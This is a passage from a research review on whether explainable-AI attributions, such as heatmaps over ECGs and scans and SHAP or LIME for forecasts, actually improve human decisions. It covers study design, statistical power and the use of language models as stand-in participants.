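Medical imaging has stronger evidence on this point. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* found that doctors generally rated heatmaps well. In one study, 97 participants from several specialties rated Grad-CAM highly for understandability and trust. The more rigorous studies were less encouraging. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate unaided and 87.7% accurate with an AI's prediction, and adding a heatmap raised their accuracy only to 88.5%. Of the decisions the neurosurgeons changed because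 of the explanations, 31% were changed for the worse.

The neurosurgeons acted on the heatmaps, but their changes made little difference to overall accuracy. *Abstracts from the British Society of Echocardiography annual meeting 2025* describes a similar experiment with heart ultrasound videos. Clinicians saw each clip alone, with the AI's prediction, or with the prediction and a Grad-CAM heatmap. The researchers concluded that current explanations may not match how clinicians reason and could impair their diagnoses.

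A doctor may find it easier to see what a heatmap refers to when it is laid over a scan or ultrasound video than over a line plot. Heatmaps should therefore be more useful for scans than for signals, so the small gain among the neurosurgeons gives little reason to expect a large gain from heatmaps over ECGs. The three-way comparison would work equally well for signals, and it is close to the reader study that Bhardwaj and colleagues proposed for ECGs.

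### Power plants, energy use and weather

Outside medicine, some practitioners already use models with explanations in their daily work. *From Benchmarks to Production* (2026) describes a system that monitors electricity production for anomalies. Before it was introduced, the operating teams received too many alarms. The system ranks deviations by severity and sends a daily report, which experts said let them concentrate on the most critical deviations. It calculates its scores from explicit features of the signals, and the teams reported that these features led them directly to physical causes and helped them make decisions faster.

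These people had real machines to look after, which no simulation can fully reproduce, but their account includes no measured comparison of decisions with and without the features. The ranking may explain much of the benefit, since a shorter list of alarms saves time even without an explanation. A feature that an engineer has chosen in advance is also easier to interpret than an attribution calculated afterwards for a neural network. The experience is stronger evidence for building models from features that people understand than for using heatmaps.

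In *Explainability Assistant* (2026), experts answered questions about a model of energy consumption, all using a dashboard first and then a chat assistant. They therefore already knew the data and the kind of question when they started using the assistant. They also rated how easy the assistant was to use and how much they trusted it. Finding answers about a model is a useful step, but the experts did not have to use those answers to make a decision, such as when to buy electricity.

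*Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (2025) describes an interface designed around the needs of people who make decisions using rainfall forecasts. These users wanted to know how well the model performs in different kinds of rain, why it made a forecast and how confident it was. The researchers report that the explanations increased decision utility and trust. An attribution helps only with the question of why the model made a forecast. A forecaster who learns that the model tends to underestimate heavy rain can correct a forecast without knowing which inputs produced it.

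In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used language models instead of people to study explanations of forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. In one task, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 saw a forecast and estimated which of four ranges the size of its error fell into.

| Information shown with the forecast and its inputs | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
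|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 35.8% | 3.33 |
| SHAP values | 38.3% | 3.41 |
| The forecasting model's usual error | 39.2% | 3.50 |
| SHAP values and usual error | 41.7% | 3.81 |
| SHAP values, usual error and a written explanation | 39.2% | 3.92 |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, but confidence rose with the amount of information. In a separate control experiment, Lukassen and colleagues found that explanatory text raised confidence whatever its content. Written explanations also made the language models worse at recognising unreliable forecasts for unusual inputs.

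These results are weak evidence about practitioners. The error was between 5% and 15% for 29 of the 60 forecasts, so anyone who always chose that range would have been right 48% of the time, more often than the language models were under any condition. The task was also a poor fit for attributions, because SHAP values don't indicate how far a forecast will be from the truth. Lukassen and colleagues call the task forward simulation, but the language models could already see the forecasting model's output and had to judge its error. The study is mainly useful as a warning to researchers who work with people that, if any text raises confidence, higher confidence is not evidence that an explanation was useful.

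### ECG heatmaps in two earlier studies

Before most of this work, *Clinical usability of deep learning-based saliency maps for occlusion myocardial infarction identification* (Riek, Gokhale and colleagues, 2024) evaluated heatmaps over ECGs for a model that detects heart attacks caused by a blocked coronary artery. Three clinicians reviewed 100 ECGs from patients with chest pain. They first judged from the plain ECG how likely such a heart attack was, then saw the heatmap and gave ratings from −3 to +3. The ratings averaged 0.96 for clinical relevance, 0.66 for helpfulness and 1.71 for confidence in the model's predictions.

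The clinicians made their diagnoses before they saw the heatmaps, and the study's abstract reports no second diagnosis afterwards. The 0.66 therefore shows that they found the heatmaps slightly helpful, but not whether they would have treated any patient differently. Asking them to diagnose each patient again would have been particularly informative because the clinicians and the model were about equally accurate, with areas under the curve of 0.855 and 0.872. When they disagreed, neither was obviously more likely to be right, and a heatmap might have helped a clinician decide whether to accept the model's diagnosis.

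The high rating for confidence must also have come from something other than the heatmaps, which the clinicians found much less impressive. They may have gained confidence from seeing the model agree with their own diagnoses.

The clinicians noticed that the heatmaps often emphasised two of the twelve leads, I and aVL, even when other leads showed obvious changes in the ST segment. Riek and colleagues suggest that the way the network combines the leads contributed to this. If the network did rely on those two leads, the heatmaps had revealed something a hospital should know before using the model. Otherwise, they would have directed the clinicians to the wrong leads. A relevance rating would be low in either case.

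In the 2026 studies of ECG heatmaps, such as Arends and colleagues' comparison of twelve methods, researchers mostly examined the methods rather than clinicians' decisions. The cardiomyopathy study included the second reading that Riek and colleagues' design lacked, but without heatmaps.

Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023) had a more negative result in an earlier study, *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*. They trained a network to recognise a patient's sex from an ECG, which doctors cannot do by eye. They hoped that Grad-CAM heatmaps would show how men's and women's ECGs differ, and that this might eventually improve the diagnosis of heart attacks in women. Two physicians examined heatmaps, including 15 for the normal ECGs that the network had classified with the greatest certainty. Neither could find an ECG feature that consistently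 matched the highlighted areas. The physicians had expected the colour to fall on the same part of every heartbeat, but it usually did not, and their confidence in the network fell.

Storås and colleagues concluded that the explanation method, rather than the network, was most likely at fault. There is good reason to suspect the heatmaps. Grad-CAM produces coarse heatmaps, and the network's last convolutional layer was so small that the researchers had to use the one before it. The network's input was also ten seconds long, which may have spread the colour over several heartbeats. Arends and colleagues later found that replacing the points Grad-CAM ranked highest hardly affected their ECG models.

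But the network may also have been part of the problem. It classified only 74% of the test recordings correctly, while other networks trained on the same collection exceeded 84%. The physicians suspected that it had responded to noise in poor-quality recordings. An earlier study also used Grad-CAM to explain how a network recognized sex from ECGs, and its heatmaps consistently highlighted the falling side of the tall spike. Grad-CAM can therefore give consistent results on this task, which makes it less likely that the method alone was the problem.

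The task made the heatmaps difficult to judge. Doctors don't know how to tell a patient's sex from an ECG, so the physicians had no established sign to look for. The difference might lie in the spacing of the waves or in a combination of several small features, which a heatmap cannot show clearly. The two physicians worked in general and internal medicine, diabetes and hormone disorders. An ECG specialist might have recognised more.

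The physicians' verdict alone does not show whether the heatmaps explained the model badly or accurately explained a bad model. A perturbation test could have helped determine which. If the heatmaps had clearly beaten a random ranking, the lack of a consistent pattern would probably have come from the network. Otherwise, the heatmaps would have been the more likely cause.

The doctors' loss of confidence could count as a success. A network that is wrong in about a quarter of its cases and reacts to noise deserves little confidence, and a hospital that rejected it because of its heatmaps would be using them to make a decision. But if the heatmaps were wrong, they might lead doctors to reject a good network. A researcher could test whether heatmaps lead doctors to the right choice by showing them the heatmaps of several networks, some sound and some deliberately flawed, and asking which networks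 they would use.

### Two explanations of one sales forecast

Saluja and colleagues worked with Futurice, a Helsinki consultancy that wanted to know how its sales activities affected the number of deals it closed. The company had relied on hunches to judge whether it was doing enough to sell. The researchers trained a model to forecast the number of deals and explained its forecasts with LIME and SHAP, so that the company could draw practical conclusions. In 2021, they tested the explanations on 60 laypeople.

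Saluja and colleagues conclude that LIME and SHAP explanations greatly helped people understand the forecasts. Participants found the LIME explanation helpful in 86 of 200 cases and the SHAP explanation in 82. Without an explanation, they understood the forecast in 7 of 200 cases.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the groups answered different questions. People who saw an explanation said whether it had helped them, while those without one said whether they understood the forecast. Someone may find an explanation helpful and still not understand the forecast, so 86 and 7 do not measure the same thing. The explanations also failed to help in more than half of the cases, by the participants' own account.

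A more serious problem is that LIME and SHAP ranked different causes first for the same forecast, yet people rated them about equally helpful. Suppose LIME ranks client meetings first and SHAP ranks written proposals first. A sales manager will schedule more meetings or have the team write more proposals, depending on which method the manager trusts. Both attributions may be legitimate descriptions of the model, but the manager has limited time, and the ratings give no reason to prefer either course.

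Even with a perfectly faithful attribution, the manager might not know what to do. The attribution describes what the model relied on, and a model can forecast well from things that do not cause sales. For example, meetings may become more frequent because clients are already about to sign, in which case extra meetings would bring in few extra deals. To find out whether attributions improve decisions, Futurice could give some of its sales teams only the forecasts and others the forecasts with attributions, then compare how the teams spend their time and how many deals they close.

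## Problems in designing a human evaluation

Anyone who tests attributions on people has to choose a task, participants, a comparison group, signals and a display. Each choice limits what the results can show. Saluja and colleagues, for instance, gave different questions to participants with and without explanations, so they could compare little between the two groups.

### The task

| Task | Example with an ECG | What a good result shows | What remains open |
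|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | A cardiologist rates a heatmap from 1 to 5 | People like the explanation or believe it helps | Whether they understood it |
| Agreeing with an output | The cardiologist sees the model's diagnosis and accepts or rejects it | The explanation changes how often people follow the model | Whether they follow it in the right cases |
| Forward simulation | The cardiologist predicts the model's hidden diagnosis | People have learned how the model behaves | Whether this helps them in their work |
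| Real decision | The cardiologist decides whether a patient needs an urgent procedure | The explanation improves decisions | Why it improves them |

More agreement with a model does not necessarily mean better decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people saw a model's prediction either alone or with a text explanation. Those who saw explanations followed the prediction more often, but their decisions were about as accurate as those of people who saw only the prediction. An exploratory analysis suggests that much of the extra agreement came on trials where the prediction was wrong. It is therefore important to score right and wrong predictions separately, because a researcher who counted only agreement would have mistaken the increase for a benefit.

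In forward simulation, an explanation can reveal the answer. The attribution for the ice-cream forecast lists +90, +50 and −20 tubs relative to an average of 400. Anyone who adds these numbers to the average gets the hidden forecast of 520 without learning anything about the model.

Researchers can prevent this by removing the explanations before the test, but people then have to remember what they learned. When Hase and Bansal did this in 2020, participants saw 16 training examples before the test and found it hard to retain what they had learned. Arora and colleagues therefore gave people one test review after every two training reviews. Baer and colleagues could leave their heatmaps on the screen because they had placed the decisive peak or valley at random. This is possible only with artificial signals, because researchers cannot move the waves in a real heartbeat.

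### Predicting a forecast

A classification model has only a few possible outputs, and the researcher knows how often a guess would be right. A forecast is a number or a whole curve. If the model predicts 520 tubs and a participant says 505, the answer is correct at a tolerance of 5% but wrong at 2%. There is also no obvious chance level, and someone who repeats last Saturday's sales may come close to the forecast without understanding the model.

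One solution is to let people sketch their answer, as Aksu, Liu and colleagues did in *XForecast* (2024). Participants drew forecasts for 20 series, first without an explanation and then with one. A researcher can score such a sketch by its distance from the model's forecast. In their automated tests, Aksu and colleagues mainly used this measure:

$$\text{distance} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\frac{|f_t-g_t|}{(|f_t|+|g_t|)/2}$$

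Here $f_t$ is the model's forecast for step $t$, $g_t$ is the participant's, and $k$ is the number of steps. If a participant draws a forecast of 480 tubs and the model predicts 520, the difference of 40 divided by the average of 500 gives 0.08. Dividing by the average makes it possible to combine scores from series of very different sizes.

Explanations that were useful according to the automated scores improved people's forecasts by 5%, while the others made them 11% worse. Practice may have affected the second sketch, but it would have done so for both kinds of explanation. A bigger problem is that the explanations described the forecast in words, for instance as a continuing decline, so people may have learned from them what to draw rather than how the model worked.

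Researchers can also ask multiple-choice questions. In *INSIGHTS*, 103 people studied six examples of a simple model's stock price forecasts, then picked that model's forecast out of three candidates. They were right 77% of the time with examples from the new method and 68% with examples from an older one, compared with 33% for guessing. The difference between the methods could be due to chance ($p = 0.08$). Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but their difficulty depends on how plausible the wrong answers are. Each person in *INSIGHTS* also answered only four questions.

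The simplest option is to ask whether the forecast will rise or fall. The chance level is then 50%, provided the test contains equal numbers of rises and falls. But if sales are now 400 tubs, someone who expects 410 and someone who expects 520 would both answer "rise", so the test can't show whether people know how strongly hot weather affects the model's forecast.

### Fourteen operators and a hidden forecast

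In *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried forward simulation with 14 control room operators from two industries. Some worked in mining, on flotation, which separates minerals from crushed ore. The others worked in paper pulp production, on delignification, which removes the substance that binds wood fibres together. Both processes respond gradually to adjustments, so operators constantly have to judge where the process is heading.

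A transformer, a type of neural network, predicted a key measurement of each process. The operators saw its forecast on a dashboard that also showed how important each sensor was to the network, how often the measurement would fall within certain ranges, and the history of any sensor they selected. For safety, the sessions took place outside the control room.

Each operator explained aloud what the parts of the dashboard meant before the researchers explained them. This showed that operators who knew less about AI had significant gaps in their understanding of the sensor importance display. The researchers then covered a new forecast with paper and left the explanations visible. The operator pointed to where they thought the forecast was under the paper and said how many units the measurement would rise or fall. The session ended with interview questions and a short questionnaire.

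Only four operators used the explanations to predict the forecast, and all four had shown a better grasp of them than the others earlier in the session. The others looked at the sensors they normally rely on and predicted the process itself. This is understandable, since covering the forecast put them in the same position as on an ordinary working day, but it meant that their answers reflected their knowledge of the plant rather than their understanding of the network.

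The sessions were still useful because they exposed problems that a perturbation score could not have shown. The flotation operators struggled to find the information they needed, and their answers to follow-up questions revealed that the dashboard left out sensors they normally consult.

Brorsson and colleagues are inconsistent about group sizes. They list eight participants from mining and six from pulp production. In the results, they count only 13 people, reporting that two of seven delignification operators and two of six flotation operators used the explanations. Later, they write that "all 8" flotation operators had trouble finding information. Four operators used the explanations whichever group sizes are correct, but the percentages for each plant are unreliable. The paper also gives no figures for how close anyone's prediction came to the forecast.

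### Balancing right and wrong forecasts

Brorsson and colleagues recommend a remedy that Hase and Bansal had suggested, which is to balance the hidden forecasts by whether the model was right. Suppose an operator ignores the explanations and predicts from experience whether the measurement will rise or fall. The operator is right 80% of the time and the model 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the operator's answer matches the model's in

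$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$$

of cases. This looks like a fair understanding of the model. If the researcher instead chooses equal numbers of right and wrong forecasts, the match drops to $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 50\%$, which is chance.

In practice, the operator's and the model's errors are unlikely to be independent, because a sudden disturbance can mislead both. If the operator is right in only 60% of the cases where the model is wrong, the match rate in the balanced test is $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 60\%$. A researcher therefore still needs a group that sees the same cases without explanations, to measure how well people do from experience alone.

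Balancing also makes the model look much worse than it is, so the same cases can't show how much people would trust it in everyday use.

### The participants

Experts who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse. Kraft and colleagues report that a significant number of sleep scorers declined, mainly because they feared that AI would take their jobs or did not want to disclose their expert knowledge. The eight who took part each received €300, and seven of them were willing to adopt the system. That result is less impressive because people who were wary of AI had probably stayed away.

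Laypeople cost far less than experts. Baer and colleagues paid their 200 participants £3 each, or £600 in total, compared with €2,400 for the eight sleep scorers. A study with laypeople can test whether a display is readable or whether people can work out a simple rule from it, but not whether a heatmap over the ST segment would help a cardiologist, who knows what the segment means.

Expertise can also make an evaluation harder, as it did when the operators fell back on their usual sensors. An expert who already has a good method has little reason to try a new one during a single session. Researchers could give experts more practice with the explanations or choose cases where their usual method fails.

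*INSIGHTS* recruited science and engineering students as "semi-expert" users. Graduate students did better than undergraduates, so even a small difference in background can affect the results.

### The comparison group

To isolate the effect of an explanation, the comparison group has to see the same predictions without it.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they were shown a biased AI's predictions with explanations, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. The biased predictions alone could have caused the whole drop, so to tell whether the explanations did any harm, one would have to compare it with the drop caused by the same predictions without explanations.

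Sometimes even that comparison is not enough, because any explanation may make people look at a signal more carefully. Aksu and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4, in place of people, to predict a forecasting model's output for series from a tourism dataset. The average distance between GPT-4's predictions and the model's real forecasts was 0.455 without an explanation, 0.341 with an explanation of a random forecast, and 0.291 with an explanation of the real one. Explaining a random forecast therefore produced about 70% of the improvement that explaining the real one did.

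The equivalent for a heatmap would be a sham, such as a heatmap computed for a different recording. If people do as well with the sham as with the real heatmap, they are not benefiting from what the real one shows about the model. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, similarly warns that a study of unfaithful explanations may measure only a placebo effect. It recommends that explanations pass computational tests before researchers show them to people.

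Researchers can also compare each person's answers with and without an explanation. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered once after seeing an AI's prediction and again after seeing an explanation. When the prediction was wrong, their accuracy was 33.67% both before and after the explanation. When it was right, their accuracy fell slightly, from 64.81% to 62.04%. The sample was small, so these results don't rule out a moderate effect. People may also be reluctant to change an answer they have just given, so this design could underestimate the effect of an explanation shown together with the prediction.

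### The signals and the display

With real signals, the researcher must choose which recordings people see. Kraft and colleagues had 14 test recordings. They chose the one on which their network did best for use in training, and four of the six next best for the experiment, leaving out two with too many false alarms. This made the conditions more comparable, but the scorers saw the network perform better than it usually does.

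The way attributions are displayed can matter as much as the attribution method. For each suggested arousal, Kraft and colleagues showed the ten most important channels over 60 seconds. They marked only positive attributions above a threshold, and the scorers could choose between three levels of detail. Some simplification was necessary because the recordings contained dozens of channels. But the scorers could not see evidence against an arousal, which might have helped them reject false suggestions. If a study with such a display finds no benefit, the cause could be the attribution method or the information missing from the display.

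Baer and colleagues removed the numbers from the axes because the values in their curves had no meaning. A cardiologist reading an ECG needs the scale to judge whether the ST segment is raised by 0.1 or 0.3 millivolts. A researcher who removed the numbers from an ECG would withhold information that doctors normally have.

People may also misread the display. When Baer and colleagues asked what pattern the AI had used, 23 of the 200 participants described the heatmap but not the curve beneath it. In *INSIGHTS*, participants first had to answer a basic question about the plot. A similar question about the colours would help researchers distinguish people who can't read a heatmap from those who can but learn nothing about the model from it.

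### The number of participants

The number of people a study needs depends on how much they differ from each other. Baer and colleagues assumed that accuracy would be spread evenly between 0.35 and 0.95, which gives a standard deviation of $0.6/\sqrt{12} = 0.173$. They planned for 50 people per group and a one-tailed test at the 5% level. With 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the smallest detectable difference is approximately

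$$d = 2.49\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}{n}}$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations in the two groups and $n$ is the number of people in each. The factor 2.49 is the sum of 1.645 for the significance level and 0.842 for the power. With the planned values, $d$ is 0.086, or 8.6 percentage points.

The actual spread was larger. The standard deviation was 0.237 in the group with fully accurate heatmaps and 0.179 in the group with 85% overlap, so the smallest detectable difference rose to about 10 points. The observed difference between these groups was 6.6 points. To detect a true difference of that size, a study would need

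$$n = \frac{2.49^2\,(0.237^2+0.179^2)}{0.066^2} \approx 125$$

people per group. At £3 each, 250 people would cost £750, which is affordable for an online study. But halving the difference quadruples the number required, so a study would need about 500 people per group to detect 3.3 points.

A longer test would not help much. If answers to different curves are independent, only about a fifth of the variance in scores comes from luck on the 20 test curves, and the rest reflects real differences between people. Doubling the test to 40 curves would reduce the number of people needed per group from about 125 to about 112. An easier rule or better training might help more, by reducing the number of people who never do better than guessing.

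A study with eight experts per group and the same spread could reliably detect only differences of about 26 points or more. Studies this small need each expert to work both with and without the explanation.

### A randomised study with cardiologists

Bhardwaj and colleagues propose randomised reader studies, which would test whether ECG heatmaps are useful in practice. Their letter only outlines the idea.

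Twenty cardiologists could each read 100 ECGs with the model's prediction, 50 of them with a heatmap as well. The researchers would choose the 50 at random and reverse the choice for half of the cardiologists, so that each ECG is read equally often with and without its heatmap. Differences between readers and between ECGs would then largely cancel out.

If ten cardiologists instead read all 100 ECGs with heatmaps and the other ten read them without, the habits of individual readers would matter much more. With a correlation of 0.05 between decisions by the same person, the 1,000 decisions in each group would provide only as much information as $1{,}000/(1+99\times0.05) \approx 168$ independent ones. The mixed design also has a drawback, because a cardiologist who learns from the heatmaps that the model responds to electrical hum will remember this when reading ECGs without them, which would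 hide part of the heatmaps' benefit.

The correct diagnoses should come from a source that neither the cardiologists nor the model has influenced. For a blocked coronary artery, this could be an angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries.

Researchers have to count overrides of right predictions separately from overrides of wrong ones. In an invented example with only two possible diagnoses, overriding a wrong prediction always gives the correct one.

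| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions overridden | 50% | 60% |
| Right predictions overridden | 10% | 20% |
| Correct diagnoses per 100 ECGs if the model is right on 50 | 70 | 70 |
| Correct diagnoses per 100 ECGs if the model is right on 90 | 86 | 78 |

The heatmaps make these cardiologists more sceptical of every prediction. This does not change their accuracy in a test where the model is right half the time, but in a hospital where it is right 90% of the time, they would make eight fewer correct diagnoses per 100 patients. A study needs many model errors to measure how often doctors catch them, so the researchers should afterwards recalculate the overall accuracy for the error rate the hospital expects.

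Researchers would also measure calibration. When a well-calibrated cardiologist is 80% sure of a diagnosis, it is correct about 80% of the time. Heatmaps could do harm if they raised average confidence from 80% to 90% while accuracy stayed at 80%, because a more confident doctor is less likely to order another test.

### Language models as participants

Recruiting 20 cardiologists is difficult, and some researchers have tried to replace human participants with language models. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) compared the answers of 14 models with the results of five earlier human studies. The tasks included learning from explanations, improving a classifier and deciding whether to watch a recommended film. The comparison mainly tested whether a model ranked the explanations in the same order as people did. The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same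 order and −1 the reverse. By task, it ranged from 0.51 for willingness to follow advice after a loan rejection to 0.76 for the film recommendations.

This average is promising, but three of the five studies compared only three conditions. Without ties, the rank correlation of three items can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and a random order gives a positive value half the time. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5 mini averaged 0.88 and the later GPT-5.5 averaged 0.71, while Claude 4.8 Opus scored −0.50 on the task of improving a classifier.

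Kenny and colleagues explain that a language model can misjudge how well people do and still rank explanations correctly, provided its errors are similar for each one. When the differences are small, uneven errors can reverse the order. Baer and colleagues' participants, for example, averaged 69.0% with fully accurate heatmaps and 62.5% with 85% overlap. If a language model's estimate was 3 points too low for the first kind and 5 points too high for the second, it would predict 66.0% and 67.5%, wrongly ranking the less accurate heatmaps higher. Differences between attribution methods may well be this small.

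None of the five studies used time series. Kenny and colleagues also gave the models the attributions as written numbers, so their results don't show whether a person can interpret colours laid over a plotted signal.

Aksu and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people on time series. They found moderate agreement between which explanations helped GPT-4 and which improved people's sketches, with a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They made agreement easier by using only examples on which their two automated scores agreed.

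The choice of GPT-4 as a substitute for people is a further problem. In a preliminary test, explanations reduced GPT-4's distance from one model's forecasts from 0.467 to 0.137. The researchers rejected Llama-3 because its distance barely changed, from 0.190 to 0.183, and their method needed a substitute that could benefit from explanations. A substitute chosen for this reason can help rank explanations, but it can't show whether people benefit from them at all.

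Other comparisons with people have also had mixed results. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, seven language models reproduced most of the conclusions of one study on counterfactual and causal explanations, though some models matched people better than others. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) found that GPT-4o did not accurately simulate the behaviour of 30 people. GPT-4o was an old model by then, but *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) found similar problems in a model trained specifically on people's responses in psychological studies. When small changes in wording greatly altered the meaning of a question, the model's answers differed notably from people's.

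Schröder and colleagues conclude that researchers must check language models against people for every new application. For heatmaps over signals, this would mean running the human study anyway, at least once for each kind of task and reader. Until then, language models are better suited to preparing a study, such as by finding confusing instructions or shortening a long list of explanations before any cardiologist takes part.
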